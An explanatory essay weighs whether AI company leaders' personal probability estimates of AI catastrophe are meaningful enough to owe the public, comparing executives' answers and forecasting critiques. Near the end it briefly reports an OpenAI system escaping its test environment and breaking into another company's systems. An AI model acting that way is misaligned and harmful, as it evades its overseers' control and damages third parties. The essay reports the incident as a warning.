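# Whether AI executives' personal probability estimates of catastrophe are meaningful enough to owe the public

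## What does an executive's "p(doom)" mean, and what would it be to owe it?

P(doom), a term borrowed from the notation of probability theory, is a person's probability that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay critical of p(doom) estimates, the term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among "rationalists", a largely online community interested in probabilistic reasoning. It became widely known after AI researchers signed a 2023 open letter about the technology's dangers. Interviewers now ask the heads of AI companies for their p(doom). Some give a percentage, some say only that the risk is not zero, and some say that nobody can put a figure on it.

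Whether the last two answers are good enough is partly an ethical question. These companies build the technology, and their leaders see systems before the public does, so people who would bear the danger seem to have some claim to know how large those leaders think it is. But an estimate of something that has never happened may be worthless, in which case nobody loses anything if an executive withholds it. Both positions depend on what the number describes, what kind of number it is, and what "owing" it would involve.

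### One term, several events

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). His estimate is unusually specific for a public p(doom) because it includes both an outcome and a time limit. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%, according to Royle's *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (2026).

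The two figures differ a good deal, despite looking alike, because Hubinger's covers ten years and Hinton's covers thirty. Anything that happens within ten years also happens within thirty, so the thirty-year probability cannot be lower. A constant 10% risk per decade would compound to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, over thirty years. Hubinger's "above 10%" therefore fits inside Hinton's range only if the risk falls after the first ten years.

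The outcomes people are asked about vary as much as the time limits. When an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for his p(doom) in 2025, he put a 25% chance on things going "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained the question as one about AI destroying humanity, but his answer may also cover much else, such as a collapse that leaves survivors. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked how likely it is that human civilization destroys itself, a question that did not mention AI as worded (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*). Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some speakers mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys four broad approaches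 to defining existential catastrophe, only one of which equates it with extinction.

King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists some of the things people mean by "p(doom)", including the probability that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in all areas), or shortly after someone builds superintelligence (a system far more capable than people). A reader's comment under King's essay imagines a conversation between Alice and Bob, who both expect AI to take control away from humanity but not to kill everyone. Alice says 90% because she counts loss of control as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only killing. They seem to disagree completely about the future, but they only define doom differently. People can also seem to agree when they don't.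 One commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* compares this to two people who each average a private list of numbers, both get seven, and conclude that they agree, although the lists may have nothing in common.

Several entries on King's list are conditional probabilities, which can be confused with unconditional ones. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century, and a 20% chance that it would cause extinction if they did. Ignoring other routes to extinction, that person's unconditional probability is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. They could honestly give either 10% or 20% as their p(doom). Some warnings state only the conditional part. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, wrote that he expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment.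 His warning, quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, doesn't include an estimate of how likely anyone is to build such a system.

The most awkward condition is how people respond to the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 40% if governments and companies do nothing more and 5% if they act well, and there is an 80% chance that they act well. The overall figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%. Someone who hears only "12%" cannot tell how much it depends on the forecast that people will act well. Sundar Pichai of Google seems to have had two such figures in mind when, in a remark that Axios quotes, he called himself optimistic about p(doom) scenarios but the "underlying risk" high. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of extinction from AI, objects to the term partly for this reason. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he asks for "action-conditional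 doom", a probability that depends on a stated course of action. A chief executive who gives an overall figure has to predict, among other actions, the decisions of their own company.

### Frequencies, model outputs and credences

Even with the outcome, time limit and conditions all fixed, a percentage can be any of several kinds of number.

The risk of dying in a plane crash is a measured frequency. Airlines have flown many millions of flights, and anyone with the records can divide the fatal ones by the total. Cosmos Institute gives an older example from 1662, when the London merchant John Graunt calculated from parish records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone who repeated his calculation on the same records would have reached the same figure.

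A 30% chance of rain tomorrow is different, because tomorrow happens only once and the probability can't be found by counting cases. Forecasters instead run a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting points, and base the probability on the share of runs in which it rains. People have reason to trust that number because forecasts come every day, and over a year anyone can check whether it rained on about three in ten of the days given a 30% chance. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration.

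A diplomat who says two governments negotiating a treaty have a 70% chance of signing it is reporting a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. No record exists of the same negotiation happening a hundred times, and no physical model covers it. One common way to give the diplomat's number meaning is through bets. At 70%, a ticket that pays one dollar if the governments sign is worth about 70 cents to the diplomat. The main rule for credences is coherence, which requires, for instance, that credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. Amodei's figures satisfy that requirement, since he paired his 25% with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well", though taken literally they leave no room for a mediocre future. But coherence does not settle which number to hold. Cosmos Institute stresses that a p(doom) of 95% and one of 50% can both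 satisfy every rule.

P(doom) is like the treaty case because no one can count past extinctions by AI, and no tested model produces the figure. Estimates may well draw on measurements, such as how often current alignment techniques fail, but, as Cosmos Institute argues, no model connects those measurements to catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgment for that step. Scribner reports that Hinton told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "really just making a wild guess".

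A p(doom) can mislead when listeners mistake an expression of uncertainty for a measurement. Axios observes that inside a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. It then asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Passengers would take that figure as a measurement, because they are used to risk figures based on accident records and engineering tests. The AI researcher may have meant something closer to "I cannot rule this out, and it would not surprise me much."

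### Deep uncertainty

Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities of its outcomes. It differs from a probability near 50%. Nobody can predict how a fair coin will land, but everyone agrees on the model and on the 50% chance of heads. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921. As Cosmos Institute summarises it, people face "risk" when they can calculate the odds, as at a roulette table, and "uncertainty" when they understand the situation too poorly to arrive at a number.

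AI catastrophe seems to fit both parts of the definition of deep uncertainty, not knowing and not agreeing. Hassabis told the Lex Fridman Podcast that it is "hugely uncertain" what these technologies will be able to do, how fast they will take off and how controllable they will be. Estimates from AI researchers run from 0% to above 99%, and Cosmos Institute compares them to a roomful of cardiologists who look at the same scans and put the probability of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis* reports that he had already made a similar argument in 2024, saying that Hinton and Yann LeCun, two eminent researchers, hold opposite views of the danger, so the matter is unknown and it is nonsense to put a probability on it. The spread of numbers probably overstates the disagreement, since some of these people are estimating different events,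 but differences in definition are unlikely to explain all of a gap this large.

### The argument for reticence

An executive who declines to give a number can defend the refusal with an argument in four steps:

1. Uncertainty about whether AI will cause a catastrophe is deep.
2. When uncertainty is deep, a personal probability is unreliable, arbitrary or misleading.
3. A number with such a fault is not meaningful.
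4. Nobody owes the public a number that is not meaningful.

It would follow that executives do not owe the public their p(doom). Few people state all four steps. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave a short version when she told Royle that the risk is not zero and that anything beyond that is "just me guessing". Hassabis said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a figure would "imply a level of precision that is not there". The Cosmos Institute essay argues the first three steps at length, but it discusses p(doom) in general, not what companies owe.

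Any sincere probability estimate is meaningful in the weak sense that it describes the speaker's state of mind. The argument needs a stronger sense, in which the listener learns something about the danger from the number. Cosmos Institute bases its essay's case on this difference, arguing that a 15% p(doom) sounds like a statement about the world but is only a statement about the person who gives it.

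The second step contains three charges, which people often run together although each needs its own evidence.

Estimates are unreliable if they tend not to match events, so the relevant evidence is how accurate forecasters have been, over what periods, and whether skill on one type of question carries over to another. Superforecasters, people selected for their unusual accuracy in forecasting tournaments, earned their record on questions with short time horizons and similar past cases. Cosmos Institute holds that such a record is no evidence of how well they can forecast an unprecedented event. Strictly, that would show only that the reliability of a p(doom) is unknown, not that it is poor.

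An estimate is arbitrary if the speaker's evidence would have supported a very different figure equally well. Such an estimate can still be right, but only by luck. One can test for arbitrariness by checking whether people's answers hold steady when the question is described differently, and whether any principle favours one description over another. The philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that every interpretation of probability faces a version of this problem with one-off events. Estimating the probability of such an event requires choosing a reference class, the set of similar past cases. Cosmos Institute offers three candidates for extinction by AI, each of which leads to a different probability: new technology going wrong, catastrophe for a whole species, and an unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence.

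Whether a number misleads depends on how the audience understands it, so finding out requires studying listeners. Even a well-calibrated estimate misleads people if they take it for a measured frequency, or think it refers to extinction when the speaker meant loss of control. An arbitrary estimate may mislead nobody if the speaker calls it a guess and the audience believes that. Hassabis's remark about precision mainly supports the charge that these numbers mislead, since it concerns what a figure would imply to others. Ibrahim's remark about guessing fits the charges of unreliability and arbitrariness better.

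### What an executive might owe

The fourth step speaks of owing a number, and "owing" could cover at least four duties.

An executive might have a duty to form an estimate, which means thinking the question through until they reach a number or a range, much as an engineer has to calculate the load on a bridge before anyone drives over it. A duty to answer when asked is narrower, because it only requires executives to sincerely report any estimate they already have. Hassabis says that he does not have a p(doom) number. If so, he does not violate the duty to answer by not giving one, and a critic would have to argue that he should have formed one.

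A duty to volunteer the estimate goes further, since it applies even if no journalist raises the subject. Hubinger did what such a duty would require when he publicly posted his figure in support of a departing colleague. This leaves open how often an executive would have to volunteer the estimate, and to whom.

Finally, there is a duty to explain the reasons. An executive could meet it without giving a number, by saying which outcomes seem possible, what would lead to them and what evidence would change the assessment. King points out that people who disagree about p(doom) may actually disagree about whether language models can ever amount to AGI, whether AGI would quickly become superintelligence, or whether superintelligence would be hard to align, and a percentage alone doesn't show which. For a similar purpose, Yudkowsky proposes that people replace p(doom) with the minimum policy they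 think would prevent extinction. The argument for reticence is about numbers, so it would need another premise to excuse an executive from giving reasons.

A duty not to deceive is weaker than any of these, since a person can satisfy it by forming no estimate and saying nothing. But it does forbid an executive who privately thinks the risk is one in five from telling the public that it is negligible. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made roughly this accusation. Axios reported that he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible", while he hears the same people express fear in private. This is one former employee's account, and he names nobody in the passage. If it is accurate, it raises a problem even for those who think no executive owes anyone a number. Answers that are true but vague are harder to judge.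 An executive who believes the risk is 20% and calls it "non-zero" has said nothing false, and whether the answer deceives depends on how large a risk listeners take "non-zero" to mean.

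## What have AI executives said when asked for a number?

Interviewers rarely ask two AI executives the same question. Some ask about human extinction, others ask for a "p(doom)" without defining it, and few specify a time frame. Two heads of AI companies have answered with percentages, while three Google executives have described the risk in words. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also described it in words in July 2026, and said six weeks later that he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate.

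### Percentages

Dario Amodei gave his 25% estimate on 17 September 2025, at a summit in Washington, when Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of the news site Axios, asked for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei said before answering. Axios reports that he talks about the danger because he thinks being frank about what could go wrong is key to things going right.

It is hard to tell whether Amodei's 25% marked a change of mind. Axios noted at the time that he had given the same figure before, while *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) puts Amodei's estimate at 10% to 25%. If both accounts are right, people who heard only the 25% did not learn that it was the top of a range. The figures may differ only because he gave a range on one occasion and a single number on another, not because he had grown more worried.

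Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, has put his number "as high as 20%", according to Axios, and Shontell says it hovers between 10% and 20%. Both reports are secondhand, and neither includes a time limit or a definition of what Musk counted as doom. In July 2025, just after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk himself said he thought AI would "most likely" be good. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. "Most likely" is less precise than the reported figures, since it is consistent with a 20% chance of a bad outcome but also with 40%. Unlike the percentage, though, the remark shows how Musk feels about running the risk.

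### Phrases

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025 that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high", but in the same remark he said he was optimistic about p(doom) scenarios. His description of the risk is the most alarming that any of the Google executives has given, yet a reporter could fairly quote him as worried or as confident. If "pretty high" describes the risk before people act to reduce it, readers can learn little from it about how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

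Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has avoided giving a number for longer, and his reasons have varied. In 2024 he argued that a probability is nonsense when eminent researchers hold opposite views of the danger. In his own interview with Fridman, in 2025, he said a figure would imply precision that doesn't exist. If the 2024 argument is right, the evidence doesn't support an estimate and Hassabis has nothing to report. But he could make the 2025 argument even if he had a rough figure in mind, because it concerns how precise a number would sound to others. In December 2025 he called the risk "non-zero", which fits both arguments because it means only that a catastrophe is possible.

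His colleague Lila Ibrahim gave almost the same answer in August 2026, when asked about human extinction. "It's not zero," she told Royle. She said the rest would be guesswork, adding, "That's the engineer in me." But she also said it would be "irresponsible" for people in her position not to talk about existential risk. In 2023 she, Altman and Amodei had all signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying the world should take the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as nuclear war.

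Ibrahim is also cautious about optimistic forecasts. Musk has said that money won't matter in 2036 because AI and robots will make goods so cheap, but Ibrahim doesn't accept that forecast either. "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like," she said. This makes her refusal to say how likely a catastrophe is overall easier to believe, because an executive who only wanted to avoid bad headlines would have no need to doubt optimistic forecasts. She was more definite about what happens if companies do nothing to reduce the risks or to invest in the benefits, saying that "we're ending up exactly where we don't want to go".

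### Altman before September 2026

On 30 July 2026, a reporter asked Altman, who was on Capitol Hill to meet lawmakers, for the percentage chance that AI would wipe out humanity. TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026) reports that he called the odds "very low" but would not give a number or even a range. He said that anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

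This is a reasonable ground for refusing to give an exact number, but a weaker one for refusing to give a range, since people usually give a range when they cannot be exact. "Very low" is already a rough estimate, and Altman presumably had some basis for choosing it over "low" or "about even".

Two wrong predictions lend some support to Altman's doubts about his own foresight, though they don't show whether an estimate of "very low" is too high or too low. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, he admitted that he had expected much more disruption soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) explains that he had assumed organisations would change how they work almost as fast as the models improved. Within weeks of the interview, an unreleased OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem,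 a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he had not expected this so soon.

In the Senra interview, Altman also said he was worried that AI could escape human control, but also about what fear of that might lead people to accept. He said many people are "so nervous about the magnitude of those risks" that they want to trade a lot of liberty for safety, and that this could leave a few companies or people in control of the technology while everyone else loses their say. SiliconANGLE took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei and his support for government regulation. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* took Altman to be against government regulation of AI altogether, although the words both outlets quote are about liberty and do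 not mention regulation.

Altman's objection concerns how people behave when they are frightened, so it would apply even to an accurate figure. He did not give it as his reason for refusing a number, and the other executives have not raised it. Hassabis and Ibrahim object that a figure would be falsely precise or a guess.

*Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated an older and much more alarming remark, in which Altman said that AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there will be great companies in the meantime. Taken literally, "most likely" means a probability above one half, so his estimate would have fallen sharply by the time he said "very low". But the second half of the remark sounds like a joke, and it would be unwise to treat the first half as a forecast.

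### The September 2026 episode

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 in posts on X, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their wording for the press, and that he hears more fear from them in private.

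Coxon's post warned that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade but gave no probability, and "could" is consistent with a chance of 1% or 60%. Evan Hubinger, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team, replied less than an hour and a half later. He began, "Jacob is correct here," and gave his personal estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

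Coxon's post claimed that people in the industry think AI could kill everyone, and that executives water this down when they talk to journalists. Hubinger's reply supports the first claim with a first-hand account of what people at Anthropic think, but it does not address the second.

Other employees joined in over the next two days. Anna Wang, who moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called the view "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone on the planet. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that he would give up his shares in the company for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo set out to collect warnings, so readers cannot tell from its list how common the view is among the thousands of people who said nothing. Not everyone who shared Hubinger's alarm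 was willing to put a number on it. Like the executives who use phrases, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no number, but his answer was clearly a warning. He wrote that he did not know his probabilities of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and keep to a narrow path between the bad outcomes.

Coxon told CNN that he was less afraid of what the models can do now than of companies using AI to make AI more intelligent. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026), he compared AI's development to *Terminator* and other science fiction films. His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as a blunder or an attempt to market Anthropic through fear a few weeks before it was due to sell shares to the public.

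#### How the number changed on its way to Altman

As the story spread, some accounts combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Hubinger had written "within the next decade", meaning by 2036. Shontell (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's exclusive interview with Fortune's Alyson Shontell*, described the prediction as a more than 10% chance of AI killing all of humanity by 2030.

The difference is large. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years means about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, while a 10% chance by the end of 2030 means about a 22% chance over ten years. Hubinger's wording is compatible with either, because "more than 10%" has no upper limit and he may expect the risk to be concentrated in particular years. But he did not give a figure for 2030.

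Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, interviewed Altman in San Francisco on Friday 11 September. *OpenAI will not go public this year* (2026), a Reuters story in Taipei Times, reports that Altman, asked whether there was a 10% chance of extinction from AI, said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate. But he thought the risk was serious enough that companies and governments should act as if they could not tolerate it. "Whether it's 10 or eight or six," he said, everyone involved has a tremendous responsibility and cannot let ego or profit get in the way. He believed they could avoid "taking any of those numbers of risk".

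In July Altman had said that he lacked the skill to produce a number. In September he added a new reason for not giving one, which was that the exact figure makes no difference to what people should do. That is plausible for the three figures he mentioned, since nobody would relax on learning that the chance of extinction was 6% and not 10%. But if the chance were one in a million, which some people would also call "very low", a company might reasonably carry on much as before. Altman's new reason therefore works only for someone who already believes that the number is, or may be, in the dangerous range.

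In Shontell's *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (2026), a Fortune feature published on 5 October, Altman makes a stronger statement. He says that nobody should take a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade, and that OpenAI has not done so and would not. This is hard to reconcile with not knowing how to make the estimate. Saying that OpenAI has never taken a 10% risk puts an upper limit of 10% on the risk from its past work. That limit may be easy to defend, because the earlier models were much weaker. The promise about the future is more demanding, because Altman can keep it only if somebody at OpenAI can recognise a 10% risk when it arrives.

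He did describe something that could partly replace an estimate. According to Fortune's account of the interview, OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning an evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intent. A safety case need not include a probability of extinction, but somebody still has to decide how strong the argument must be, which depends on how much risk is tolerable.

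#### What the companies did next

Amodei responded to the alarm on Saturday 12 September by calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it makes models more capable. Shontell reports that Anthropic also committed to giving independent evaluators permanent access similar to its employees'. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"* (2026) shows that he wanted other companies to do the same. Evaluators with such access could tell the public something about the danger without relying on any executive's p(doom).

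The next day CBS broadcast an interview with him. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks. He also called the speed of the technology's development a "warning sign". Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, had accused executives of softening their language, and Amodei's accusation was harsher. But in the quotation Amodei doesn't name a company or a particular lie. Companies could lie about many other things related to AI risk, so the quotation alone doesn't prove that executives hide their private estimates.

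Altman and Musk both backed a slowdown as well. On 14 September Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, reported a post in which Altman described two ways that AI progress could go very badly. One was that humans lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable". The other was that a single person, company or country uses AI to gain enormous power. He had discussed both dangers in August, but had stressed then that fear of the first could bring about the second. In the September post he gave them equal weight and described a "narrow middle path" between them. Scribner's account includes no odds for either danger.

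Three chief executives called for a slower pace within about a week, though one has a p(doom) of up to 25%, another has one of up to 20%, and the third will not give a figure. Their agreement lends only modest support to Altman's view that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on a number, because "slower" can mean a delay of weeks or years, and a person's estimate of the danger could well affect how long a delay they would accept.

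### The answers side by side

| Executive | Date | Answer | What the question or answer was about | Stated reason for giving no number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "Optimistic", but underlying risk "actually pretty high" | p(doom), undefined | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | No number; "non-zero" in December | Human civilization destroying itself (Fridman interview) | A figure would imply precision that is not there |
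| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25%; also reported as 10–25% | Things going "really, really badly" | Gave a number |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Reported in 2025 and 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), undefined | Gave a number |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | July 2026 | "Very low"; no range | AI wiping out humanity | Not good enough at statistics or prediction |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | "It's not zero" | Human extinction | Anything more would be "just me guessing" |
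| Sam Altman, OpenAI | September 2026 | No estimate; a 10% risk is "unacceptable" | Human extinction by the end of the decade | Does not know how anyone could make the estimate |

Altman's answers changed the most, though perhaps less than they seem to. Calling a 10% risk unacceptable is consistent with calling the risk "very low", because a person can think the real risk is far below 10% and still find 10% intolerable. The questions also differed, since TMZ's reporter asked for Altman's own estimate and Shontell asked about a figure somebody else had made famous.

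The timing also doesn't suggest that he was simply reacting to new evidence. One of OpenAI's AI systems had escaped its closed test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in what he later described as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. Fortune had covered the incident by 22 July, eight days before he told TMZ that the odds were "very low". He may have been moved by further troubling reports over the summer, including some that OpenAI's models had turned up on a dozen other websites, or by the public reaction to Coxon. His emphasis clearly changed between August, when he stressed the harm that frightened people might do, and September, when he stressed the need for companies and governments to act.

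Hassabis and Amodei have been steadier. Hassabis has offered different arguments but no figure, and Amodei repeated his already familiar 25% in 2025. None of the percentages in the table has a time limit. The only question with a deadline was about extinction by the end of the decade, and Altman declined to give a number.

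## Are estimates of AI catastrophe too unreliable to use?

Executives who call p(doom) estimates guesswork have some academic support. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a sound way to make such estimates or to find out which forecasters are good at it.

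They say they object only to governments using these numbers to make policy, because a government that limits what people may do should be able to justify the limit to them, and a forecaster's unexplained 10% doesn't do that. They accept forecasting AI catastrophe as an academic exercise and allow that forecasts may help companies. But their reasons for distrusting the numbers are general, so if they are right, a chief executive's estimate has the same faults as anyone else's.

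### No similar cases and no theory

Most estimates of risk come from counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing from the records of similar drivers, perhaps those of the same age in the same city. The estimate might shift by about 20% depending on which drivers the insurer counts as similar, but it is still accurate enough for selling insurance.

Political events are harder to forecast. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave superforecasters their name, uses the example of whether Greece would leave the eurozone in 2015. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters do well on questions like this, but they think extinction by AI is much less like any past event. People have compared it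 to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these comparisons helps anyone judge whether a company will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct set of past cases to compare it with, and they don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

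A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilization, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power a human-level system would need, based on comparisons with the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind those estimates far shakier, and the estimates don't cover loss of control at all. A reader commenting on their essay adds that an asteroid forecast can leave out human behaviour, at least at first, while AI exists only because people build it.

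Even a large body of data may not be enough to estimate the risk of extinction reliably. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, in which the number of deaths per attack follows a clear statistical curve. Extending the curve to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack causes extinction in the next 50 years. But titotal advises against taking that number seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a slight bend in the curve could make the true figure a thousand times smaller. Estimates of AI catastrophe have even less data behind them, since AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism and the systems people fear most do not exist yet.

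Without cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the same complaint eight days after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic posted his estimate of more than 10%. She calls a p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that the public has to trust the reputation of the person who gives the number, because there is no method behind it to trust. She also thinks that combining many experts' answers doesn't help, since an average of baseless numbers is also baseless.

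### Why a track record does not settle it

People often trust a forecaster with a good track record, even one who can't explain a forecast. Researchers measure track records with scoring rules such as the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all of a forecaster's questions. Lower scores are better. A person who gives an event a 10% chance scores 0.01 on that question if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

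Like Cosmos Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good score on ordinary forecasting questions makes someone's estimate of AI catastrophe much more reliable. If someone with an excellent record of predicting elections said that aliens would land within a year, few people would start preparing, because skill at predicting elections has no obvious connection to aliens.

Forecasts of rare disasters are also hard to test, because the absence of a disaster is only weak evidence for a lower forecast over a higher one. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 10%, and no disaster happens. The forecasters gave this outcome probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, so it favours the lower forecast by 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1 to 1. To favour it by 20 to 1 would take about 32 independent and comparable non-events, since 1.1 to the power of 32 is about 21. If each test lasted a decade,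 that would take 320 years. A single disaster would favour the higher forecast by 10 to 1, but if the disaster were extinction, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that F would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that no one can detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks.

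That conclusion depends on the mix of questions. F and G differ on only one question in a hundred, and only slightly there. If they were tested only on one-in-a-million events, the results would favor F over G by 20 to 1 after about 300 events had failed to happen. Scoring can therefore detect exaggeration when there are many comparable rare events, such as rare diseases or equipment failures. There is no such set of events for extinction by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism about scoring seems right for this question.

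They also argue that estimates of AI risk are probably too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about human extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules may raise estimates further. Under the logarithmic score, anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which no later forecast can offset, so a forecaster with only a vague range in mind has a reason to report the upper part of it.

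### Does the argument count against low estimates too?

Molly Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor within weeks in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She worked at Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, so she had a professional interest in the debate. She mainly argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and Hickman asks by how much.

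She also values numbers because people can track how they change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December and 45% on 28 January, the day President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". It rose to 70% on 11 February, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article saying that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This record is impressive, but Narayanan and Kapoor already trust forecasters on this kind of question. Forecasters had earlier wars to learn from, and everyone knew the answer within three months.

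In her better example, one person puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The optimist gives a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the pessimist gives 80%. If the attack happens, the pessimist moves only from 10% to 10.2%, but the optimist has to revise sharply. Hickman moves the optimist to one in a thousand, which is further than the rules of probability allow. Learning that a 1% event has happened can multiply a probability by at most 100, so the optimist could only reach one in ten thousand. Her point still holds despite this error, because although no one can score a forecast of extinction in time for it to matter, the beliefs behind it may imply other forecasts that can be tested soon.

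Several readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that without a reference class, a theory or a relevant track record, a person who says 0.01% is guessing as much as a person who says 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that forecasters might also underestimate the risk. They find the reasons for this less persuasive, and leave them aside because the people who want governments to restrict AI use high estimates and should have to justify them.

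That division of labour makes sense in a debate about restrictions, but it is harder to defend when the speaker runs an AI company. Sam Altman called the odds of extinction "very low" while his company was building more powerful models. Anyone who relies on a low estimate to continue something that could endanger others also owes an argument for that estimate. The lack of a reference class affects "very low" as much as 25%.

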